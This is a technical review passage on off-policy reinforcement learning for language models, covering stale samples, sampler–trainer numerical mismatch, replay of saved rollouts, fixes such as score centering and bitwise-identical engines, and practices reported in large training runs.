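The tasks differed in how often the starting model already gave good answers. In one, the reward was highest for the shortest answers, which the starting model rarely wrote. With fresher samples, PPO shortened the model's answers faster and further. In another, the reward was highest for answers of average length for the dataset, and the age of the samples made almost no difference. Both results fit the coverage theory, under which a fixed sampler is adequate if it already produces good answers often.

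The pattern held beyond tasks about length. On AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model achieved higher reward when trained on fresher samples, with both REINFORCE and reward-weighted training.

Reusing samples also makes training more off-policy, but it was less harmful. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. Maximum likelihood training on the best of several answers improved with two passes but got worse with many more. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's clipping. Maximum likelihood has no clipping, so it keeps pulling the learner back towards the old sampler.

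### Better answers or closer answers

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the better source of preference pairs for DPO depended on the model. They trained three models for two rounds. In each round, the pairs came either from UltraFeedback, a public collection of other models' answers, or from the model itself at the start of that round. The same preference model labelled both kinds of pairs. The table gives win rates, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark.

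| Source of the pairs | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 always improved more when trained on its own answers than on stored ones. Phi-2 always did better with stored answers, and training on its own sometimes made it worse. Zephyr needed training on stored answers first, after which training on its own helped much more.

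Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. At first, a model lacks examples of good behaviour and benefits from varied data. Once it can produce good answers, it benefits from high-quality ones. To tell the stages apart, they measure how often the preference model scores the learner's answers above the stored answers. This was 62% for Llama-3 before training and 23% for Phi-2. For Zephyr, it rose from 40% to 66% after one round on stored data.

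This measure predicted the better source in most cases. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers, when the measure was 58% but stored data still gave the larger gain. The result could also simply mean that people should train on whichever answers are better. The learner's own answers may work better because they are good, because they are close to what the learner would write, or both.

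Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on a third source, Llama-3's answers to the same prompts, which were better than the stored answers but less varied. Llama-3's answers raised the untrained Zephyr's length-adjusted win rate by 5.4 points, and the stored answers raised it by 12.7. After a first round of training on stored data, Llama-3's answers added 8.6 points, stored answers 3.0 and Zephyr's own 12.5. By then Llama-3 and Zephyr had fairly similar benchmark scores (24.6% and 20.8%), so the extra four points from Zephyr's own answers might come from how close those answers are to the model being trained. But without the length adjustment, Zephyr's own answers and Llama-3's gave practically the same win rate, about 37%.

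The same difficulty affects *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), which trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, with DPO on its own answers in seven languages. The model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model selected the best and a clearly below-average one to form a pair. *CROCO* then repeated the procedure with answers from a different model, aya-3B.

Training EuroLLM on its own answers raised its average benchmark score in 10 of 14 settings, by up to 3.6 points. With aya-3B's answers, the gain was often close to zero and at most 1.7 points. That largest gain was in Danish, where aya-3B's answers did better than EuroLLM's own. Averaged over the seven languages, EuroLLM's own answers added 0.7 points when each language had a separate model and 0.4 when all shared one, compared with about 0.1 and 0.2 for aya-3B's answers.

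The experiment doesn't fully support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the origin of the data matters and its quality doesn't, because aya-3B is a smaller model and its answers got lower reward scores. The two models also sampled at different temperatures, 0.7 for EuroLLM and 0.1 for aya-3B, which affects how much the answers to a prompt vary.

The source of the answers made a larger difference when they fine-tuned EuroLLM on only the best answer to each prompt. Training on its own best answers changed the score by −2.7 to +5.0 points, depending on the language and setting, while training on aya-3B's lowered it by 2.5 to 10.3 points. In a small test in Danish, drawing new answers during DPO training did no better than using a fixed set of the starting model's answers. The version with new answers drew 16 per prompt instead of 64, so this is weak evidence against online sampling.

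### Reinforcement learning on stored answers

A model can also improve by reinforcement learning on answers it did not write. Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, used 8,321 Python programs that people had submitted to 609 programming problems, and their recorded test results. Each group contained at least one correct and one incorrect program. The loss was REINFORCE with normalised group advantages and no importance weights.

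On MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, pass@1 rose by 48% for Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and by 15% for the 7B version. Five of the six models improved, but longer training made them collapse. The 0.5B model peaked after four passes over the data, and by the seventh it solved no problems. The study didn't include a matching run on the models' own programs, so we can't tell how much of the collapse was due to the source of the programs.

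In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated a training run while changing almost nothing. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems for 1,000 steps and saved all the rollouts, 16 for each of 256 prompts per step. They then retrained the same starting model on the saved batches in the original order, with the same rewards, loss and learning rate.

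The second run would have been identical to the first if the arithmetic had been perfectly deterministic, but its pass@1 on MATH-500 rose briefly and then fell almost to zero by step 100. With token importance weights capped at 2, pass@1 stayed close to the first run's until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

They repeated the test with SmolLM2-360M-Instruct on GSM8K. As accuracy collapsed, the KL divergence per token from the original policy to the replayed one grew by several orders of magnitude. Marek and Ryabinin's score centering slowed this growth, but even combined with importance weights it did not match the original run.

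### A pull and a push

The explanation lies in how the baseline acts when the learner differs from the sampler. Take one prompt with rewards of 0 and 1. Let μ be the policy that generated the saved batch, p its success rate, and π the learner that trains on the batch now. The average update is

g = w · E [ (r(y) − p) ∇ log π(y) ],  y ~ μ

The weight w depends on the algorithm. It is 1 for REINFORCE, 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO, and 1/p for MaxRL, which the main experiments use.

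Let μ⁺ be the sampler's distribution restricted to correct answers, so that μ(y) r(y) = p μ⁺(y). The update then splits into an average over correct answers and an average over all answers:

g = w p · ( E_μ⁺ [∇ log π(y)] − E_μ [∇ log π(y)] )

For a fixed distribution q, the divergence KL(q ‖ π) depends on π only through the average of −log π over samples from q. Each average above is therefore the negative gradient of a KL divergence, which gives

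g = w p · ∇ [ −KL(μ⁺ ‖ π) + KL(μ ‖ π) ]

The first term pulls the learner towards the sampler's successful answers. The second, which comes entirely from the baseline, pushes the learner away from the sampler. This push is zero in on-policy training, because π equals μ and the gradient of KL(μ ‖ π) is zero at its minimum, but it returns whenever the two policies differ.

A tabular example with one correct and one wrong answer illustrates the effect. The sampler gives the correct answer 60% of the time, and the algorithm is MaxRL, so w·p is 1. The table shows the change in the correct answer's logit before multiplying by the learning rate.

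| Learner's probability of the correct answer | Pull | Push | RL on stored answers | On-policy RL | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 0.6 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

On-policy updates shrink as the learner improves. Training on the stored answers applies the same +0.4 update wherever the learner is, because the push exactly offsets the weakening of the pull. This is the constant drift that Arnal and colleagues found for a baseline equal to the sampler's mean. The learner keeps receiving the update that suited the original model at that step, even after it has moved past that model.

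In this tabular case, an early error persists without growing. Sheng and colleagues argue that in a neural network, where prompts share weights, the push can amplify the error from one update to the next. The derivation explains why nothing corrects the error, but it doesn't prove that training must collapse. The main evidence for amplification is the measured growth in KL divergence.

Replay also works in some cases. Tang and colleagues' ordered data reproduced their online run. They attribute this partly to the IPO loss holding the learner close to the starting model. Sheng and colleagues also trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, with MaxRL. Replaying its saved samples with the RL loss came within 0.6 points of the original at every k up to 1,024. Each answer in that task is a single label, and each image had 1,024 samples.

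### Maximum likelihood on the same rollouts

The last column of the table suggests maximum likelihood training on the sampler's answers as a remedy. This training minimises KL(μ ‖ π), the divergence that the baseline increases. If the learner has moved past the sampler, the update moves it back towards the sampler.

Sheng and colleagues therefore discarded the rewards and trained the starting model to reproduce all the saved rollouts, both right and wrong. They made one update per batch, in the original order. At the first batch the average update is zero, because the starting model generated those rollouts. From the second batch on, the rollouts come from a slightly improved policy, and the model being trained stays about one step behind it.

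The resulting model followed the original run's whole learning curve. At regular checkpoints on four benchmarks, the average gap in pass@k, for k from 1 to 32, was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points. The model also kept up with a separate run on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about who is lying, as that run rose steeply from almost no correct answers to about 70%. The final results also matched for Qwen3-4B-Base, and for runs that used GRPO or RLOO, another common algorithm, instead of MaxRL.

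The learner needed no rewards, but rewards had determined how the original policy changed, and therefore which answers went into each batch. If every batch had come from the starting model, the learner would have had nothing to learn on average.

### The same rollouts in a different order

If the learner moves towards whichever policy generated the current batch, the order of the batches should determine its final policy. Sheng and colleagues tested this with the maths run from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using each batch once.

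The model that saw the batches in reverse order started with the best rollouts. Its pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, close to the final result of the original run, then fell back to about 57% as the model worked through earlier and earlier batches. A model that saw the batches in random order levelled off below the original run. On all four benchmarks in this test, the original order ended closest to the original run, followed by the random order and then the reverse order.

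Tang and colleagues also found that shuffling hurts, but they used a preference loss, which needs pairs close to what the current learner would produce. The reverse run here shows that maximum likelihood training can start directly on answers from a much later policy. The order matters here because later updates override earlier ones.

### Recovery from the last batch

The earlier batches may therefore be unnecessary if only final performance matters. Sheng and colleagues trained the starting model repeatedly on the last batch alone. The table gives the remaining gap to the original run in percentage points, averaged over values of k.

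| Model and benchmark | Starting model | All batches in order | Last batch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Knights and Knaves | 71.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| SmolLM2-360M, GSM8K | 22.6 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

For Qwen, 4,096 rollouts were enough, which is 0.1% of the number the original run produced. SmolLM2 was an exception because it needed more than one batch. Its gap fell to 3.0 points with the last 5 batches and to 0.9 with the last 50. A shortage of rollouts probably doesn't explain this, since each SmolLM2 batch contained 32,768, eight times as many as Qwen's. A small model trained to solve mazes also needed more than one batch. Its pass@1 was 15.7% with the last batch and 24.7% with the last ten, compared with 25.2% in the original run.

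This success seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' failed attempt to train on answers from their finished policy. The difference is probably due to the losses. Maximum likelihood moves the learner towards everything the better policy writes, while a preference loss uses only the contrast between two of its answers. Tajwar and colleagues found that methods that lower the probability of bad answers generally beat maximum likelihood on stored data, but their stored answers typically came from the starting model, and the training signal has to add more when the sampler is less like the desired policy.

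### Finding a distribution and learning from it

Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding a better sampling distribution, and much less into learning from it. The original maths run drew about 4.1 million rollouts. A few thousand samples from the good policy it reached were enough to train the starting model to the same accuracy, but those samples were available only after the run had found that policy.

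How much the search found varies between tasks. On MATH-500, 16 rollouts from the last batch were enough for about three-quarters of the improvement in pass@1. Sixteen solutions are too few to teach a model much mathematics, so most of this gain probably came from abilities it already had. A model trained only on Knights and Knaves logic puzzles also improved from 57.4% to 67.4% on MATH-500, close to the 70.8% of the model trained on maths. The puzzles themselves are a stronger test of what the search found, because the starting model solved only 2.1% of them per attempt. A single late batch was nearly enough to restore the final result there too.

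Two models with matching accuracy can still differ. With all three algorithms, the replayed model had a higher pass@k than the original at large k on some maths benchmarks. The largest language model tested had 4 billion parameters, and the two exceptions make it risky to assume that one batch would be enough after a much longer run.

The rollouts were also useful for training other models. Sheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on the last batch from the 1.7B run. On MATH-500 and Minerva, another set of maths problems, the 0.6B model closely matched a student trained on new samples from the final 1.7B model, but it fell behind at large k on two harder competition benchmarks. They also trained one 1.7B model by alternating between the last batches from the maths and puzzle runs. It scored 70.8% on MATH-500, the same as the maths model, and 68.3% on the puzzles, compared with 69.7% for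 the puzzle model.

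## Experiments with outdated samples and mismatched software

In most of the experiments so far, researchers deliberately trained a model on another model's answers or its own earlier answers. In large training runs, policy lag and engine mismatch are usually side effects of making training faster.

### Where the lag comes from

In synchronous training, the weights cannot change until the model has written the longest answer in the batch. According to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, one batch of 32,000-token answers from a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours to generate, while the processors reserved for training are idle. Asynchronous training avoids this wait and is usually two to three times faster, according to *Stable Asynchrony*. Reusing a batch for several updates also saves sampling time but increases lag.

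*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model writes an answer from the lag added while the finished answer waits in a queue. For example, if the sampler writes four equal parts of an answer with weight versions 10, 11, 12 and 13, the tokens are on average 1.5 versions old when the answer is finished. If the learner then trains on the answer at version 18, waiting has added another 5 versions, for a total lag of 6.5.

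In the runs with Qwen3-8B, the lag from writing answers stayed fairly constant, but the lag from answers waiting in the queue kept growing because the samplers produced them faster than the learner used them. The longer queue did not speed up training, since the learner was already running all the time.

Discarding answers above a certain age would shorten the queue but could shift training towards easy problems, because hard problems tend to need long answers, which take the longest to write. PACE discards only the surplus in the queue. It also counts the lag from writing less when newer weights still assign the text similar probabilities. PACE raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 18.7% over unfiltered asynchronous training in the same time, and it matched synchronous training with 47.1% less processor time.

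### What happens as lag grows

PACE measured the effect of lag directly by training Qwen3-8B on answers that were at most k updates old. Over the first 400 updates, larger values of k slowed learning, and k = 8 was the slowest. That is too few updates to tell whether a larger k also lowers the final score.

In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths with 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch. They used GRPO, GSPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets the probability of good tokens rise further before clipping. With all three, accuracy on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competition problems fell as the number of updates per batch rose.

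Their own method, selective importance sampling (SIS), improved accuracy at every setting but did not stop the decline. For each token with importance weight w, SIS changes the weight to 1 with probability w/M and otherwise leaves it at w. Here M is the largest weight that any likely token could have had at that position.

The test comes from rejection sampling, which turns samples from one distribution into samples from another by discarding some of them. Li and colleagues argue that a weight of 1 adds no bias because the tokens that pass follow the learner's distribution. But SIS also trains on the tokens that fail, and the combined update is biased. Suppose the sampler gives two tokens 50% each and the learner gives them 75% and 25%, so M is 1.5. The first token always passes and gets a weight of 1 instead of 1.5. The second passes a third of the time, which gives it an average weight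 of 0.67 instead of 0.5. If both tokens earn a reward of 1 and there is no baseline, SIS removes half the drift towards the sampler.

The bias may even be useful, because it pulls the weights towards 1, which reduces noise. SIS raised GRPO's average on four maths benchmarks from 49.1% to 52.6%, and DAPO's from 51.2% to 55.1%.

Most tokens passed the test, even though accuracy fell with more updates per batch. This is possible because the test evaluates each token given the text before it. The learner and the sampler may assign similar probabilities to nearly every token but different probabilities to the few that determine which method a solution uses.

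Other methods tolerate much longer lags. *Stable Asynchrony* lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and uses a baseline designed to reduce noise. Training stayed stable with samples 128 updates old, and on a long task with tool use it reached the same performance as synchronous training 2.5 times as fast. M2PO, a comparison method in the PACE experiments, limits the average squared importance weight, which determines the effective sample size.

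### How a small mismatch can grow into collapse

Yao, Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that using separate engines for sampling and training makes supposedly on-policy training off-policy. Unlike lag, this mismatch remains when the sampler receives the latest model weights. To correct for it, they proposed capped token weights, which several open-source training libraries adopted.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers that both earn a reward of 1, and there is no baseline. The learner initially gives each answer a probability of 50%, but the sampling software gives the first one 50.5% with the same weights. As in the earlier example of drift, the average update moves the learner's probabilities towards the sampler's. If the sampler's probabilities were fixed, the learner would stop at 50.5%. But the sampler receives the learner's new weights after every update, and its software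 adds the error again. If the error is constant on the logit scale and the learning rate is 1, the learner gives the first answer 90% after about 330 updates, even though both answers earn the same reward.

Marek and Ryabinin consider this feedback loop the main cause of collapse under engine mismatch. It would also explain why supervised fine-tuning is stable on text from a completely different model. That text comes from a fixed distribution, which limits how far the learner can drift.

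One experiment used Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Slight changes to the sampler's weights created a mismatch with the model being trained. When the sampler never received new weights, training was stable only with rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. When it received new weights regularly, training was least stable with those rewards and most stable when the group's mean reward was subtracted, out of the three schemes tested.

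Subtracting the group mean reduces the drift but does not remove it at every position in an answer. After a good first step, the expected advantage is positive, so later choices drift towards the sampler even if they don't affect the result. After a mistake, later choices drift away from the sampler.

Larger mismatches led to earlier collapse. When Qwen3-0.6B was trained with capped token weights and three levels of noise in the sampler's parameters, training was stable at the lowest level but collapsed after about 180 updates at the middle level and about 40 at the highest.

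Fakoor and colleagues observed a similar collapse with a more realistic mismatch. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base in 16-bit precision and sampled from it in FP8, an 8-bit format that can speed up generation. Every batch was fresh, so lag did not contribute to the collapse. They compared GRPO with P3O, their method, which sets its cap and KL penalty from the effective sample size.

| Training reward | GRPO | P3O |
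|---|---|---|
| Peak, at step 16 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| From step 22 | Below its starting value | Above 0.49 |
| From step 27 | Below 0.1 | Above 0.49 until step 35 |

By step 30, the GRPO model scored below the untrained model on all five maths benchmarks, while the P3O model remained above it. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, neither method collapsed, and GRPO finished slightly ahead. Fakoor and colleagues ran each configuration once, with the learning rate still rising, so the experiment does not show how often FP8 sampling leads to collapse.

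P3O failed in another test, which used a sampling temperature of 0.6. The software recorded the sampler's probabilities before applying the temperature, so the importance weights did not reflect the real difference between sampler and learner. At a temperature of 1.2, GRPO collapsed on Qwen3-4B-Thinking and P3O did not, but again neither method could measure the mismatch.

Engine mismatch tends to be worse in mixture-of-experts models. When Li and colleagues trained one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with DAPO, its accuracy rose and then fell, its entropy dropped almost to zero, and its gradients became about a hundred times larger. Recording which sub-networks the sampler used and using the same ones during training reduced the instability. SIS also reduced it, and combining the two methods worked best.

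A method that tolerates outdated samples may still fail when the sampler and trainer compute probabilities differently. Marek and Ryabinin tested Qwen3-0.6B with two samplers, one that received new weights only every 64 updates and one that ran in 8-bit integers. PPO and DAPO tolerated the delay, but training collapsed with the 8-bit sampler. They attribute this to clipping, which limits the ratio between the trainer's and sampler's probabilities as it grows with changes in the policy. Numerical error moves this ratio away from 1 even when the policy has not changed.

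### Making the two engines agree

One remedy is to remove the mismatch. Zhang, Chai and colleagues at Google explain in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (2026) that the sampling software writes one token at a time, while the training software processes whole answers in parallel. The two therefore add up the same numbers in different orders. To make their results *bitwise identical*, with every digit the same, developers need matching low-level routines whose results do not depend on what else is in the batch.

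*No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, from the developers of the open-source text-generation program vLLM, compares training Qwen3-1.7B with and without bitwise agreement between the probabilities computed by the sampling and training software. Neither run used outdated samples. The run with identical probabilities learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward.

vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a run by the company Fireworks with a larger model, GLM-5.2. With mismatched engines, clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. With bitwise agreement, clipping discarded no tokens and training remained stable. The discarded tokens suggest a second way in which mismatch does harm, since clipping can remove useful tokens just because the two engines rounded differently.

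Fakoor and colleagues' tests with fresh samples fit this explanation. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking using GRPO with clipping ranges of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the final rewards were 0.20, 0.47 and 0.51. The clipping range made a large difference even though only engine mismatch could move the ratios away from 1 in these runs. It made very little difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

*Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends bitwise agreement to asynchronous training. It describes REINFORCE Zero, which makes the engines agree and then multiplies each token's gradient by its importance weight, without a cap or filter. When the engines are identical, the mismatch factor in the importance weight is exactly 1, so the weight corrects only for lag.

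Shen and colleagues argue that the remaining weights are safe to use without a cap because lag changes probabilities smoothly, whereas engine mismatch fluctuates. Mismatch alone would give a weight of 10 to a rare token with a probability of 0.0001 in one engine and 0.001 in the other.

REINFORCE Zero trained stably for 20,000 updates. It ran at lags of 2 and 8 on maths and also learned at a lag of 64 on tasks with tool use. It completed training steps 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training. Both setups used matched engines, so the speedup comes from running asynchronously. Matching the engines reduced generation throughput by 8.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For the newer V4.1-Flash, the time for a generation step with matching was within 10% of that for the fast version without it.

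REINFORCE Zero still has the bias of token weights. The stable run at lag 64 means only that this bias did not derail training.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of training coding agents, suggests that better numerical agreement may not be enough to prevent collapse. The researchers aligned the two engines more closely, which reduced the KL divergence between them from about 0.0003 to 0.00012 with no loss of speed. They also recomputed the sampler's stored intermediate results whenever it received new weights. Two of their earlier training set-ups still collapsed despite these fixes, and a third stayed below 60% on its format check. Some mismatch remained, so these findings don't contradict the results with exact agreement, but they suggest that some collapses have other causes.

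### Cancelling the drift

Marek and Ryabinin reject exact agreement as impractical because it takes extensive engineering and uses the processors less efficiently. It also does not remove the lag. They instead leave the mismatch in place and subtract the average drift at each position, a method called score centering. In the example with two equally good answers, the average update consists entirely of drift, so the correction reduces it to zero.

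Uncapped importance weights also cancel the drift, but they multiply the gradient, so one rare token can dominate an update. Score centering instead subtracts a quantity that does not depend on the sampled token.

The exact calculation needs the sampler's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. For 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens each, storing these would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the learner's probabilities. Training then takes less than 1% longer.

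They tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with three levels of sampler precision. The KV cache in the table stores the sampler's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

| Sampler | No correction | Capped token weights | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 58% | Similar | Similar |
| KV cache reduced to 4-bit floating point | Collapsed | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers with a 4-bit integer KV cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

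The figures are accuracy on the training problems. With FP8, even uncorrected training was stable for all 800 steps, whereas GRPO was unstable in Fakoor and colleagues' run with a different model. Score centering had a clear advantage only with the most severe mismatch. Marek and Ryabinin use severe mismatch in short runs as a substitute for mild mismatch in long ones because they assume that drift accumulates. Training collapsed earlier with more noise, which supports that assumption, but none of these experiments tested a mild mismatch over thousands of updates.

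Making the sampling and training probabilities agree exactly was much less burdensome in the DeepSeek examples than Marek and Ryabinin's argument would suggest. But a developer who samples in 4-bit precision and trains in 16-bit cannot get identical probabilities, and score centering helped most in that situation.

### When score centering needs a penalty

Score centering has a weakness that shows when the sampler lags far behind the learner. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 updates, Marek and Ryabinin got better results by combining score centering with importance weights than by using score centering alone. *Regularized Score Centering* explains that even with score centering, the advantages depend on the old sampler's continuations, as they do with token weights. In a game, for example, collecting a resource may seem useless if the old sampler rarely used it afterwards,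 even though the learner now would.

The proposed remedy is a KL penalty that keeps the learner close to the sampler at each token. The penalty's reference changes whenever the sampler receives new model weights. On Countdown with the longest refresh interval, the version with the penalty and capped weights scored about 65 percentage points higher than score centering alone. In maths training with a dense model (one without separate experts), the penalty changed accuracy by less than one point.

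The difference was larger when the model acted as an agent. The table shows final scores in percent, averaged over three runs. Decoupled PPO uses separate policies for the importance weight and for clipping.

| Task | Capped weights | Decoupled PPO | Score centering | Score centering and capped weights | With KL penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0 | 74.8 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 74.8 |
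| Cooking game (TextWorld) | 19.8 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 99.9 |
| Using apps (AppWorld) | 0 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 |

In BabyAI, a navigation game, score centering with the penalty reached about 18%, compared with 1.8% for decoupled PPO. But decoupled PPO did just as well on WebShop, so score centering is not always necessary for stable training with lag. The WebShop results for score centering alone had a standard deviation of 36 points across the three runs, almost as large as the average.

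The two studies also differ on how to estimate the correction. Marek and Ryabinin found that storing the 128 most likely tokens worked as well as the exact calculation in all their tests. *Regularized Score Centering* reports better final scores from estimating the correction with extra tokens drawn at random from the sampler. The advantage appeared in every comparison, but the maths comparisons had only one run per method.

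### Training without ratios

In GRPO, the importance ratio both scales a token's gradient and determines when clipping removes it. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) switched off each function in turn while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown with two updates per batch. Training became unstable without the clipping, but it stayed stable without the scaling and the model learned only slightly less well.

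Removing the scaling was also harmless with DAPO and GSPO. Removing the clipping was not always harmful, since Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide advantages by their standard deviation, remained stable without it for 300 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this stability to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates.

With only one update per batch, GRPO's ratio is always 1, so clipping never takes effect. GRPO collapsed in this setting during an 800-step run, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that even on-policy training needs a limit on how far the policy moves. A mismatch between the sampling and training software could also have contributed to the collapse, since a ratio computed entirely with the training software stays at 1 even if the sampling software used different probabilities.

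Their replacement, likelihood-gated policy optimisation (LGPO), looks only at the learner's current probabilities. It skips any answer whose average token probability, calculated as a geometric mean, is above about 0.86. The reason is that changing a token's probability p by a small amount δ changes the distribution by a KL divergence of at least about

δ² / (2p(1 − p))

The effect of the same small change is therefore about 25 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. The formula also gives large values for very unlikely tokens, but LGPO has no lower limit because answers with a very low average probability are rare and excluding them did not help.

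LGPO stayed stable in the 800-step run where GRPO collapsed. It also reduced training time by about 18% compared with a standard GRPO set-up that recomputes the old probabilities. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, average accuracy on four maths benchmarks was 26.0% for LGPO and 25.5% for GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it was 34.0% for LGPO and 33.0% for GRPO.

These runs made at most four updates per batch, so the samples were never more than three updates old. At such short lags, most importance ratios are close to 1, and removing them changes little. This result does not apply to a lag of 64 updates, where the ratios can be much further from 1.

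When Li and colleagues compared different weights on Qwen3-8B-Base, the method of limiting the ratio mattered more than whether there was one:

| Weight on each token | Average on four maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Always 1, no clipping | 47.3% |
| Ratio, no clipping | 48.1% |
| Ratio with GRPO's clipping | 49.1% |
| Capped ratio (CISPO) | 54.4% |
| SIS with DAPO's clipping | 55.1% |

CISPO and SIS both keep gradients that GRPO's clipping would remove. Zhang and colleagues' gate removes whole answers, and they did not compare it with CISPO or SIS in their main tests. The choice of remedy depends on the problem. Matching the engines does not correct for lag, score centering does not correct for the sampler's continuations, and a likelihood gate uses no information about the sampler.

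### What the scores can hide

These experiments measure stability, speed and final score fairly directly, but the training reward can be misleading. In an asynchronous run, the reward is based on the sampler's answers. If the sampler keeps old weights for a long time, its answers can continue to earn good rewards while the learner gets worse. *Regularized Score Centering* found such a decline by testing the learner separately.

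Even results on a separate test depend on the test's settings. In Fakoor and colleagues' clipping experiments, the models trained on answers of up to 1,024 tokens. When the researchers later allowed answers of up to 16,384 tokens, every trained model, including those trained with P3O, scored below the untrained one on every benchmark.

Few of these studies examine which answers a model has learned or lost. Fakoor and colleagues measured pass@k after the FP8 runs. GRPO's average was below the untrained model's at every k they tested and never exceeded 6%, so the model had lost solutions it could previously find with repeated attempts. For stable runs, most comparisons use average reward or accuracy. An age limit that discards long answers and a likelihood gate that discards confident ones could produce the same average accuracy but leave the model able to solve different problems.

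## What laboratories report from large training runs

Most of the controlled experiments trained models with a few billion parameters for a few hundred updates. AI companies now run reinforcement learning at a far larger scale. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares the processor hours used for reinforcement learning with those used for pre-training. The ratio was about 5% for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and more than 170% for Beam, which the company Reflection released in October 2026.

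The main evidence about samplers in large training runs comes from companies' own technical reports. A company usually trains its main model once, with many changes from the previous model, and publishes a report only if the result is good enough to release. Such a report can show that a method works in a large run or that a particular failure occurred, but it rarely shows which change caused the result, because that would require a second run without the change.

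### How old the samples are

The most detailed account is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which each token uses 23 billion. Reflection trained it with a method similar to GRPO on about 10,500 processors for four weeks, producing over 100 million rollouts. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took more than an hour. About one training step in five included at least one rollout that had taken more than six hours.

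Reflection gave the samplers new weights after every update without waiting for slow rollouts to finish. The samplers continued their unfinished answers with the new weights, so a long answer could contain tokens from many versions of the model. On average, tokens were five versions behind the learner. Reflection set no hard limit on age, but it started fewer new rollouts when the samples got too old. The largest part of the lag came from version differences between rollouts in the same group, because GRPO computes its baseline from the group's results and a quick rollout has to wait for slower ones.

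NVIDIA set tighter limits for the specialist models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Rollouts could be at most one update old in training for agent tasks and two in training for reasoning. Zhipu recorded every weight version that contributed to an answer and discarded the answer if the oldest version was too far behind, but *GLM-5* (2026) does not give the threshold. Zhipu also reset the optimiser whenever the samplers received new weights, because it regarded training on samples from new weights as a new optimisation problem.

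When a model's weights change partway through an answer, the model still uses intermediate results computed with the old weights. NVIDIA left these results unchanged when it trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Reflection recomputed them only when the agent began its next turn. Until these results are recomputed, the sampler is a mixture of old and new weights that no single saved copy of the model could reproduce exactly. Each token's importance weight can still be correct, as long as the software records the probability it used to sample that token.

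### Which samples the learner never sees

MiniMax found that the order in which rollouts finish can destabilise training. Its agent tasks took anywhere from seconds to hours, so if the learner took whichever rollouts finished first, the early batches contained mostly short, easy tasks and the hard ones collected in later batches. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a compromise in which the learner may take any finished rollout from the first 30% of the queue. With 1,000 rollouts waiting, it can take the first 300 in any order, but it cannot take the 301st until it has taken the first.

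Reflection gave each type of task a deadline and discarded rollouts that exceeded it. This limits delays, but a correct approach that always takes too long never earns a reward. Zhipu discarded rollouts that failed because the agent's test environment had crashed. If more than half of a group remained, it repeated valid rollouts to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it dropped the group.

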